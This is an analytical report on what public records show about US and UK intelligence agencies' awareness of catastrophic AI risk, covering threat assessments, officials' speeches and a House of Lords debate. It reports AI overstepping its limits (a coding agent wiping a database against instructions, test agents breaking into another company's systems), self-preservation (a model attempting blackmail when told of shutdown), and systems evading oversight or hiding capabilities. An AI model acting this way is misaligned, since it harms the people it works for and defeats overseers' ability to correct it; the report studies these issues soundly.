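# What the public record shows about intelligence agencies and catastrophic AI risk

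## What awareness and response would mean for an intelligence agency

Intelligence agencies are government organisations that gather information about threats to a country, much of it in secret, and report their assessments to the country's leaders. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on a national or global scale through misuse, loss of control, or conflict between states over it. Governments keep intelligence agencies partly to avoid being surprised by grave dangers, which raises the question of whether the agencies know about this one and are acting on it. Their assessments are mostly secret, so outsiders must rely on speeches, published threat reports, laws, budgets, court papers and press accounts. To judge an agency from these sources, readers need to know what its job is and what it would have to do to count as aware or responsive.

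### The agencies and their work

Most countries separate intelligence work abroad from intelligence work at home. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Britain's MI6 run human sources in other countries. MI5 looks for spies, terrorists and saboteurs inside the United Kingdom. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) does the same in the United States, alongside ordinary federal police work. Signals intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), intercept communications and other electronic signals.

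The US intelligence community has 18 organisations. *Intelligence Community*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists two independent agencies, nine parts of the Department of Defense (including the NSA) and seven parts of other departments (including the FBI). The Director (DNI), a post Congress created in 2004, heads the whole community and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. Britain's central assessment body is the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which also sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government.

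Intelligence about a threat reaches a president or prime minister by a fairly regular route, which the US Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides into six steps. Suppose the question is whether a foreign state could steal a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In the planning step, the president's advisers and the National Security Council make the question a priority. Collection might then bring in intercepted messages between hackers, reports from a source in a foreign laboratory, and that laboratory's published papers. Processing means decoding, translating and sorting this material. Analysts then weigh it, set out alternative scenarios, and warn if they see cause. Dissemination means delivering the finished assessment to decision-makers, for instance in the President's Daily Brief. The last step, evaluation, means collecting their reactions,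 which often lead to new questions.

Intelligence agencies leave decisions to the policymakers who read their assessments. An agency can warn that an AI company's security is weak, but a department or Congress would have to regulate the company. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that binds all US intelligence analysts, forbids them from shaping an assessment to promote a policy. An agency is therefore unlikely to campaign for slower AI development, and the absence of such a campaign is little evidence of what its analysts believe.

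The US Intelligence Community describes its analysts' warnings as concerning developments abroad, but American companies build most of the leading frontier models. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* does define intelligence to include information gathered inside the country and any matter bearing on national security. Still, while a foreign spy in an AI laboratory is clearly an agency's business, it is much less clear that a dangerous experiment by the laboratory's own staff is.

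### Cyber defenders and AI testers

A forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is fair evidence of what an intelligence agency thinks, because cyber defence and intelligence agencies overlap. The NCSC has published guidance and helped the victims of cyberattacks since 2016, according to its *What we do*. The government formed it from parts of MI5 and GCHQ, and it is now part of GCHQ. The NSA also does both signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Security Magazine's *NSA to Launch Cybersecurity Directorate* (2019) describes the directorate in which the agency combined foreign intelligence and cyber defence.

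An AI security institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or planning a biological attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) were set up in civilian departments, for science and commerce respectively, and neither is an intelligence agency. Their findings may well reach intelligence analysts, but a published test result by itself shows only what the testers know.

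Jay Clayton, who became US director of national intelligence in August 2026, now also holds an AI policy post. In October, President Trump made him head of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, which the president prefers to call "super intelligence" (AFP, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Trump charged the force with keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests. When Clayton speaks about AI, listeners cannot always tell whether he is giving an intelligence judgement or the administration's policy.

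### Three kinds of catastrophic risk

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Agencies have long experience with this pattern because it involves an enemy whose intentions a spy can try to discover. In one case of misuse, which fell far short of catastrophe, the AI company Anthropic found that the Iranian regime had used the company's models to track US Navy ships, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*.

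Loss of control, which requires no human adversary, occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Experts disagree about how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a production database against explicit instructions, a case that arguably meets the European definition but clearly fails the stricter one. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel has since chosen language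 close to the European code's, defining loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

Rivalry between states can be dangerous even if every AI system does what its operators tell it. A government that fears falling behind may skip precautions, steal a competitor's model or strike first. Theft matters because a model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored as computer files. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, and can try to strip out its safeguards. Stolen models make misuse easier, and a race also raises the risk of losing control of AI systems.

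An intelligence agency's habits and legal powers are best suited to countering misuse and theft, so it will probably talk more about those in public than about loss of control. Its statements about Chinese spies or criminal hackers are not evidence that it has thought about an AI system nobody can stop.

The abilities of frontier models in 2026 make all this urgent. AI has found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, cited the case in a November letter telling Clayton that defences were not keeping pace. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Models also help to build their successors, although none yet improves itself with full autonomy. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per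 cent of the code it merged as of May, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, pursuing ends their makers did not intend, could take over large parts of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The code figure and the forecast both come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how powerful its models appear. The evidence for the July break-in is stronger, because both companies have described it and outside researchers have examined it.

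### When harm becomes a national matter

The US government has set thresholds for other hazards. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), published by the Department of Homeland Security and drawn up by officials from several departments, including ODNI, lists 23 events that could test the whole nation's preparedness. None of them concerns AI, and the thresholds vary by type of event. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire qualifies once direct losses pass $100 million. A cyberattack with physical effects qualifies at one death or $100 million, a cyberattack on data at $1 billion, and a dam failure at one death. A nuclear terrorist attack has no minimum. The full results of the 2011 assessment are secret. The *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) updated it.

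Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took over the billion-dollar line for data attacks, which they put at about $1.4 billion after inflation. They call loss-of-control events below it Deviation. Above it lies Bounded Loss of Control, where the damage is great and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict Loss of Control is permanent and as severe as possible, human extinction being the example. They went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. They then scored each of the 12 for severity and for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

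score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The chart scores a cost of $1 as 0, $550 trillion as 100, and the $1.4 billion threshold as 62. It uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so it effectively has one dimension. Its cheapest scenario costs $30 billion, about twenty times the threshold, so the literature has no costed example of the smaller accidents that an agency would probably face first.

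Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes its taxonomy as approximate, and the threshold it borrows is high. A cyberattack by an AI system that blacked out a city and killed one person would be a national-level event by the 2011 criteria, yet could rank as only a Deviation if it cost less than $1.4 billion. The criteria also fit some AI dangers poorly. Officials considered only events with a distinct beginning and end and set aside lasting problems such as intellectual property violations, so a steady leak of AI research abroad would not have counted, however much it cost. The Department of Homeland Security also cautioned that, where it relied on historical data, it might understate unlikely but very costly incidents, especially technological accidents, and loss of control would be such an accident.

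### How analysts express probability

Intelligence analysts use estimative language, fixed words that stand for ranges of probability, and rarely give a bare percentage. Ordinary usage is too loose for this. In a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, respondents broadly agreed on what "likely" meant but had no satisfactory agreement about "possible", "might" or "we believe". The American scale below comes from ODNI, and the British one comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

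| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
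| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The words can mislead a reader who does not know the scale. A danger that American analysts call "unlikely" may have a 45 per cent chance of happening, and a British "realistic possibility" has a little less than an even chance. Neither scale includes "could" or "might", so an official who says that AI could help terrorists build a weapon has made no prediction that events could prove wrong.

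British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement separately from its likelihood. They call it high, moderate or low according to their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. AI changes quickly and offers few precedents, so low confidence would be natural in a judgement about catastrophe. That rating would mean that the estimate may change, without indicating how large the danger is. In the United States, ODNI wants analysts to make difficult judgements even at the risk of being wrong, to examine alternatives when an improbable event could have large effects, and to name signs that would change their minds. The method of indications and warning turns such signs into a standing watch list.

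### Five levels of response

An agency can do more or less about a risk, and each level of response tends to leave different public evidence.

1. Mention. An official names the risk, as the head of MI5 did in a speech about AI systems that may escape human control. The trace is the speech, interview or report.
2. Judgement. Analysts state how likely the danger is, over what period and with what confidence. Published threat assessments and testimony to legislators are the usual places to find this.
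3. Task. Someone with authority orders the agency to do something about the risk. Laws, executive orders and deadlines for reports show it.
4. Resources. The agency gets money, staff or a unit for the work, and outsiders may notice a budget line, a new office or job advertisements.
5. Action. The agency warns a company, exposes an attacker or stops a theft. An advisory, a criminal charge or the company's own account may reveal it.

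Mention and judgement are signs of awareness, and the other three are forms of response. An agency may act without saying so publicly, so the lack of a public trace is weak evidence that nothing has happened. A mention on its own is also weak evidence, because it takes so little effort.

The theft of a frontier model illustrates all five levels. Clayton made a mention on 16 October 2026, when he told CNBC that companies and the government both need to be wary of espionage against AI firms. A judgement would be more exact. An agency might write that a foreign state will probably copy the weights of a leading American model within a year, and add in a separate sentence that it has moderate confidence in this. A task might be an order from the president for ODNI to report by a fixed date on how well the laboratories guard their models. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's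 risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, but that order went to a White House task force and covers far more than theft. Congress would provide resources if it paid for a team of counterintelligence officers to work with AI companies. The team would reach the level of action when it told a laboratory about an intruder and the laboratory shut the intruder out. Most such cases would stay private, but one might occasionally end in court, as with the OpenAI software engineer whose arrest became public in October 2026. He is accused of hiding a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings, not of copying a model.

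## What US intelligence has said in public

Congress requires the US intelligence agencies to publish the Annual Threat Assessment, a joint account of the threats facing the country. The National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, prepares the text, and the heads of the main agencies then testify about it to the Senate and the House. Because the assessment represents 18 organisations, and not just what one official chose to mention in a speech, it is the most likely place to find a public judgement about catastrophic AI risk.

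### Four years of threat assessments

In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) devotes about 370 words to AI, in a chapter on technology that also covers quantum computing. Most of this is about competition between states. The analysts call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", explain why advanced chips matter, and describe China as the most capable competitor, aiming to replace the United States as world leader by 2030. They note that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. They say it could also help design weapons, assist both cyber attackers and defenders, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

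Two of the section's fifteen sentences touch on control. In one, the analysts write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. In the other, they call for "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Neither sentence gives a probability, a time frame or a level of confidence, and the first is closer to advice than to an assessment. The analysts make much firmer judgments on other subjects. They project that the number of missiles threatening the US homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they judge that hardship in Cuba and Haiti will "almost certainly" continue in 2026. On the five levels of response, the two AI sentences count as mentions.

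It is also unclear how broadly the analysts meant "AI autonomy". The warning comes at the end of a paragraph about targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, and it applies to "these applications", so it may be more about a drone picking the wrong target than a general-purpose model escaping its developer's control. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) treats it as a warning about warfare. The sentence about keeping control of "the machines" is broader, but the analysts give no example or explanation.

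Earlier editions gave AI less room, as Defense One notes, but the list of dangers did not simply grow from year to year.

| Edition | Space for AI | Dangers linked to AI | Closest words on control | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Part of a passage on new technologies | AI and biotechnology spreading faster than companies and governments can respond | The need to prevent dangerous outcomes | – |
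| 2024 | Part of a passage on new technologies, with further mentions | Deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated viruses, chemical weapons, surveillance, repression | Unintended consequences of AI | The phrase about dangerous outcomes |
| 2025 | Mainly in passages on China and Russia | China's plan to lead by 2030, Russian deepfakes, Russian AI on the battlefield | None that Defense One reports | Any account of what the deepfakes were for |
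| 2026 | Its own section of about 370 words | Chinese competition, targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, AI autonomy | Humans must "maintain control of the machines" | AI in disinformation and election interference |

The 2024 edition repeats a sentence from the 2023 edition in weaker form. In 2023 the analysts wrote that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms, protect privacy and prevent dangerous outcomes. In the 2024 version, which Taylor (2024) quotes in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, they wrote that the pace makes it "challenging" to shape norms, and they no longer mentioned dangerous outcomes.

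The 2024 analysts, however, were more specific about what could go wrong. CDO Magazine lists deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated viruses and unconventional weapons among the unintended consequences they foresaw. New chemical weapons are closer to a catastrophe than most of what is in the 2026 AI section. The nearest equivalent there is a general reference to weapons design.

Model theft also came up in 2024. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, testified to senators that the bureau was increasingly concerned about it and was working harder to protect the American AI industry. A week earlier, police in California had arrested a Chinese national accused of stealing AI material from Google, his former employer. Wray feared that China's hackers, already formidable, would use stolen models to become much more effective.

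Election interference is the most conspicuous omission in 2026. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI in election interference or disinformation in that year's report and hearing. At the 2024 hearing, according to Defense One, three senior officials had raised AI's role in influence and propaganda. Brett Holmgren, who led the State Department's intelligence bureau, expected generative AI to let actors with few resources interfere in elections. Avril Haines, then DNI, said Russia was using AI in its influence operations in Ukraine, and CIA Director William Burns described AI-made videos meant to inspire lone attackers.

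The omission extended beyond AI. In Rev's transcript, *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, the committee's leading Democrat, says that for the first time since 2017 the assessment has nothing about foreign attempts to influence American elections. He argues that the threat remains but the agencies are no longer free to speak honestly about it, and he points out that the DNI has closed the centre Congress created to coordinate the response. Warner is a political opponent of the administration, and the transcript does not prove his explanation. Whatever the motive, the omission shows a difficulty for readers of the assessment, because a subject can disappear from it within two years even though officials had recently described actual cases.

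Some headlines about the 2026 edition claimed more than its text supports. Defense One's headline called AI "a top global threat", and The Defense Post's was *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*. In the report, the U.S. Intelligence Community lists its top concerns for the homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition among major powers, and weapons of mass destruction, but not AI. The section on cyber threats names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, and does not mention AI either. The body of Defense One's article is more careful than its headline, describing AI as a "major subtheme" that shapes other threats.

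### What Gabbard told Congress

Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, presented the assessment to the Senate committee on 18 March 2026 and to the House committee the next day. She told both that she was conveying the agencies' assessments, not her own opinions. Her remarks on AI were short but went further than the written assessment in two places.

Gabbard filled the gap in the cyber section in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), where she said that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, with both attackers and defenders using it to work faster and more effectively. This is a judgement about misuse, since "likely" is on the American probability scale. It is a loose one because she gave no period and did not say how much faster the threats would grow.

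Gabbard also said that humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is the plainest reference to loss of control in her testimony, because the threat she describes does not depend on a foreign enemy or a criminal. However, "may" is not a term on the probability scale. She added "across all domains", which military officials use to mean land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, so she may have had autonomous weapons in mind. She gave no example of a machine doing this.

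Gabbard's statements differ slightly on China. The prepared version, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), mentions China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and says that wide adoption of AI poses risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." When she spoke to the Senate, she left out both the 2030 aim and the remark about being overtaken, and called the risks "serious". In the House version, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), she restored the 2030 aim and kept "serious". These changes do not alter the assessment, and every version treats the spread of AI as risky regardless of which country leads.

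She gave one concrete example of AI misuse, saying that in August 2025 "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions in several countries. She did not name the tool or the source of the information.

The details match a case that Anthropic published that same month. A criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had threatened to release it unless they paid. Anthropic's list of victims also included health care, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The resemblance is so close that Gabbard's staff very probably took the example from the company's report. That would not be improper, since a company can see how customers use its models and an intelligence agency often cannot. But the example therefore shows little about what the agencies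 had found out themselves.

Defense One attributes to Gabbard the claim that the operation was "China-run". She referred only to "cyber actors" in her prepared text and both delivered versions, and Anthropic had described a criminal, not a state. The article may have mixed up two cases, because in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a separate espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The error makes the example look like a finding by the agencies about a rival state's use of AI, which Gabbard did not offer.

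### Older lists of AI dangers

The Department of Homeland Security, whose intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community, publishes a Homeland Threat Assessment of its own. The latest edition is for 2025 and came out in the autumn of 2024. Ken Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, an article by an independent journalist who covers national security, gives its five AI dangers:

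- disinformation, deepfakes and election interference;
- cyber operations and financial crime;
- use of AI by violent extremists, including to radicalise others;
- the spread of chemical and biological knowledge;
- attempts to break AI's safety controls or to poison the data it trains on.

All of these dangers begin with a person who intends harm. The list does not include an AI system that gets out of control without anyone tampering with it. The spread of biological knowledge could still lead to a catastrophe if a group used it to start an epidemic. Election interference, the first danger listed, is the one that no longer appears in the 2026 joint assessment, which followed a change of administration.

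In March 2021 the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040*, part of a series of studies that look about twenty years ahead. *Global Trends 2040* lists runaway AI as an existential risk, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It describes existential risks as threats that could damage life on a global scale. It calls such events improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommends identifying them early so that societies can become more resilient.

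This was again a mention, with no separate estimate for AI, in a study that described possible futures and did not claim to predict them. The council also prepares the Annual Threat Assessment, so unfamiliarity with the idea of runaway AI cannot explain why the 2026 report was so brief and did not mention it.

Staff at the intelligence community's own university have written about the subject more directly. In a short paper, the National Intelligence University (2023) urges ODNI to develop controls for the problems of "explainability, alignment, and control" before deploying any AI system. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The paper argues that people cannot predict from human experience how an AI will behave. In one of its examples, a chatbot built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 encouraged a patient to commit suicide during a controlled test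 of its fitness for medical use. The paper does not commit the agencies to anything, and it concerns the systems ODNI might use rather than the danger from frontier models in general. But it shows that people inside the community knew the central ideas of AI safety research by 2023.

### Ratcliffe's nuclear comparison

At an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 30 June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe recalled discussing frontier models with the president's national security and economic advisers. He said it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The text is in the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026).

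Just before this, Ratcliffe had said that the CIA must adopt AI widely because progress around the world was raising the stakes in competition with adversaries. Just afterward, he said he could not predict how far the technology would go but would do everything possible to get his officers the best tools. He added that no approach is risk-free and that the agency has to move fast and be aggressive. Earlier in the speech, he had accused adversaries of trying to steal American advances and use them for their own purposes.

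The comparison is therefore mainly about competition, and secondarily about theft and hostile use. Ratcliffe did not discuss an AI system that its operators cannot stop. His closest remark, towards the end, was that human choices will still set the direction and that good intelligence needs human judgement. The speech does not support reading the phrase as a warning of catastrophe, though readers who see it on its own may well take it that way.

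An analogy with nuclear weapons can support opposite policies. Governments raced to build the bomb before their rivals did, but they also controlled it with guards, codes and treaties because an accident or a theft would be intolerable. Ratcliffe drew only the lesson about beating rivals. His remark is decent evidence that he and some of the president's advisers regard frontier models as extremely powerful, but poor evidence of any analytic judgement about risk, because he presented it as something that came up in conversation and cited no finding by the CIA's analysts.

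### Do the agencies see AI as a catastrophic threat at all?

Klippenstein has argued that they do not. He published his article on 14 September 2026, during a public scare that a widely read resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had helped to set off. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction, and that some put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent or far higher.

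Klippenstein thinks almost everyone has a stake in this debate. AI companies profit from the attention their warnings bring, and the largest would probably benefit from licensing rules that smaller firms could not afford. Two of the best-known sceptics, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, also have a stake, because they champion models that anyone can download and such rules would hurt that business. Klippenstein prefers to listen to the intelligence agencies. He concedes that they sometimes inflate threats, but says that on AI they "echo none of the hysterics". He presents three sentences from the 2026 assessment as everything the agencies have to say about AI's dangers, adds the Homeland Security list and some RAND Corporation studies, and concludes that AI magnifies existing threats.

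He is right that the assessment's AI section doesn't mention human extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising. The assessment covers the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the coming year. If the agencies had agreed in March 2026 that an AI system would probably escape control within that year and do enormous damage, they would have had good reason to include at least an outline of that judgment. The omission suggests that they had reached no such agreement, or none they were willing to publish.

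However, he undercounts the AI passages. Besides the sentences he quotes, the U.S. Intelligence Community says that AI and quantum computing create new risks that need "serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". It also says AI could be used in weapons design and cyber operations. It does not forecast catastrophe in these passages, but its mention of "new risks" is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agencies see only old ones.

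Even if AI "merely" magnifies existing dangers, it could still cause a catastrophe if the magnification is large enough. Klippenstein correctly points out that propaganda, hacking and fears of biological weapons all existed before AI, but the age of a threat tells us little about how bad it can become. Epidemics are ancient, for example, and one that a small group designed with AI's help could kill millions. The agencies would have to estimate the size of the effect to settle the matter, and these documents contain no such estimate.

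Magnification also fails to cover loss of control, because officials who ask for humans to keep control of machines are not describing an old enemy with a better tool. Klippenstein quotes both of the assessment's sentences about loss of control but doesn't discuss what is distinctive about them. He would have a stronger argument if he said the sentences were too brief and vague to count for much.

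The agencies are less disinterested than Klippenstein's argument requires. Ratcliffe wants his officers to adopt AI quickly. Gabbard told Congress that the 2026 assessment followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, and Klippenstein says that Trump treats AI as part of a new cold war with China. Analysts might have focused the assessment on Chinese competition and written little about loss of control because they had looked hard at the danger and found it small, or because they had simply followed the president's priorities.

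A public summary is a poor guide to what analysts leave out. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers further information "in a classified setting", and OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* argues that the assessment probably could not have included more detail, because its conclusions draw on large volumes of secret material. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* points out that the assessment does not name Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure that US officials had discussed openly for years. The National Interest (2026) praises much of the assessment but also complains that it hedges on specific cyber operations under way. The agencies certainly knew about Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, so their failure to mention human extinction does not show that they have dismissed it.

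The report's focus on the next year only partly explains why it has no paragraph on advanced AI. The same report includes a missile projection for 2035, discusses the risk of armed conflict through the end of the decade, and spends a page on a quantum computer that no country has yet built. It could also have included a paragraph on the dangers of advanced AI, even though they may be a decade away.

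Other official statements have gone further than the passages Klippenstein relies on. The National Intelligence Council named runaway AI as an existential risk in 2021, and Gabbard spoke in March 2026 of machines that might act on their own against Americans' interests, but neither predicted extinction. His thesis would be more accurate if it said that US intelligence has publicly acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, has never published an estimate of its likelihood, and has said far more about China and about people who misuse AI.

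Even that version describes the agencies' public position before the summer of 2026. The latest assessment is based on information available up to 14 March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Klippenstein wrote two months after the break-in, but the intelligence documents he cites all predate it. The next Annual Threat Assessment should appear in early 2027 and will be the first in which the agencies can take the break-in into account.

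## What other countries' services have said in public

Ken McCallum, the Director General of MI5, warned publicly about AI escaping human control in October 2025, five months before the American agencies published their 2026 assessment. A year later he spoke about it again and announced a new centre to assess threats from AI. Most of the evidence below comes from these two speeches and a House of Lords debate that took place between them. The search covered only Britain and left out speeches by the heads of MI6 and GCHQ, so it cannot show what they or other countries' services have said publicly.

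### The warning of October 2025

McCallum gave his annual speech on the threats facing Britain on 16 October 2025, to an invited audience at MI5's London headquarters, and MI5 (2025) released the text. He discussed AI last, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, in about 290 words. He began with misuse, saying that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyberattacks. He then briefly described how MI5 itself uses AI, and spent the remaining half of the passage on loss of control.

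He said MI5 needed to "scope out the next frontier", meaning the "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". He had described misuse as something that terrorists and states already attempt, but he said only that autonomous systems may get out of control at some point. He did not say how likely this was, when it might happen or how much damage it could do.

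McCallum said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scare-mongering. He was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", he said, and was on the whole optimistic about technology. He did not name any films, but Holden (2025), reporting the speech for Reuters, mentioned the *Terminator* series, in which an AI system becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity. McCallum then said that AI may never "mean" us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. This suggests that he was setting aside malice more than disaster. AI safety researchers make the same distinction when they worry about a system that pursues a badly specified goal without any ill will. McCallum did not say whether he thought such harm could be catastrophic.

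He named MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in connection with the risk, telling the audience that "you would expect" such organisations to be thinking deeply about what defending the country might require in the years ahead. Taken literally, this describes the listeners' expectations, but he then added "We're on the case", and so claimed that work was under way. He did not say who was doing it, what they had produced, or whether "we" meant MI5 alone or all three bodies. Outsiders can check AISI's part because the institute publishes research on the subject, but they cannot check MI5's or GCHQ's work this way.

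McCallum was much more specific elsewhere in the speech. He said MI5 was investigating 35 per cent more people for involvement in state threats than a year earlier, had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots, and had helped to stop 19 late-stage terrorist plots since the start of 2020. He also announced a new team, the Interventions Centre of Expertise, for cases involving vulnerable young people, and said where it was based, but he announced nothing comparable for AI. On the five levels of response, the speech counts as a mention, with a claim of further work that outsiders could not verify.

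Some press coverage made the work sound more advanced than McCallum had described. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) opens with British spies starting work on "tackling" the risk from rogue AI, which suggests countermeasures. McCallum had spoken only of scoping and thinking.

### The warning in Parliament

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum in a question for debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable.

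A House of Lords Library briefing for the debate distinguishes two ways of losing control of AI. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising AI properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, they trust it too much, or competition pushes them to automate. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, for instance by hiding what it can do. McCallum's word "evade" points to the active kind. The briefing reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant danger. The Library wrote the briefing about six months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

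The briefing also covers what Britain had done about loss of control. AISI had research teams working on control and alignment, and the science department had set up a Central AI Risk Function to coordinate efforts across government. Ministers had signed declarations at international summits and commissioned a study of emergency preparedness. No intelligence agency ran any of this, and the researchers cited MI5 only for its warning.

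Twelve peers spoke before the minister replied, according to the official record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Fairfax had prepared his speech with help from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. He wanted ministers to recognise publicly that such AI threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. When he repeated McCallum's warning, he left out the words "potential future" and went straight on to a statement by AI experts about extinction. Baroness Harding spoke of "very real fears, expressed by the head of MI5 no less". McCallum's name lent weight to the campaign, although he had not mentioned extinction or superintelligence or asked for a ban.

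Lord Goldsmith cited an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer when told it would be shut down, and called this a glimpse of what losing control looks like. The Library's researchers describe a similar study, in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information, but note that it took place in a hypothetical corporate environment. Such tests show how a model can behave under pressure in an invented situation, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would behave that way in ordinary use.

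Other speakers approached the question differently. Baroness Bennett thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and was more concerned about society's reliance on electricity and data, having just seen a power cut hit 45,000 households in Berlin. Baroness Kidron argued that AI will evade control because people have built systems in which nobody is responsible and nobody can intervene in time. Her scenario is close to the Library's passive route and does not require an especially intelligent machine. She feared that Britain would become dependent on a few foreign suppliers long before any dramatic accident.

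Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that McCallum's warning had been about responsibility, not panic or science fiction. He said the government had to ensure that AI works at a scale and speed that people can control. He cited AISI's tests of more than 30 frontier models and its plan to distribute up to £15 million for alignment research as evidence that the government was acting. He noted that some experts expect artificial general intelligence, often described as human-level AI, by 2030, and said the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. He accepted none of Fairfax's three demands and defended the policy of regulating most AI at the point where people use it.

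Leong referred twice to the government's collaboration with "the national security community", without naming an agency or describing its work. The peers pressed him on laws, regulators and AISI, but none asked what MI5 or GCHQ was doing about the risk McCallum had raised. As a result, the debate provided no detail about the agencies' work beyond the earlier statement "We're on the case".

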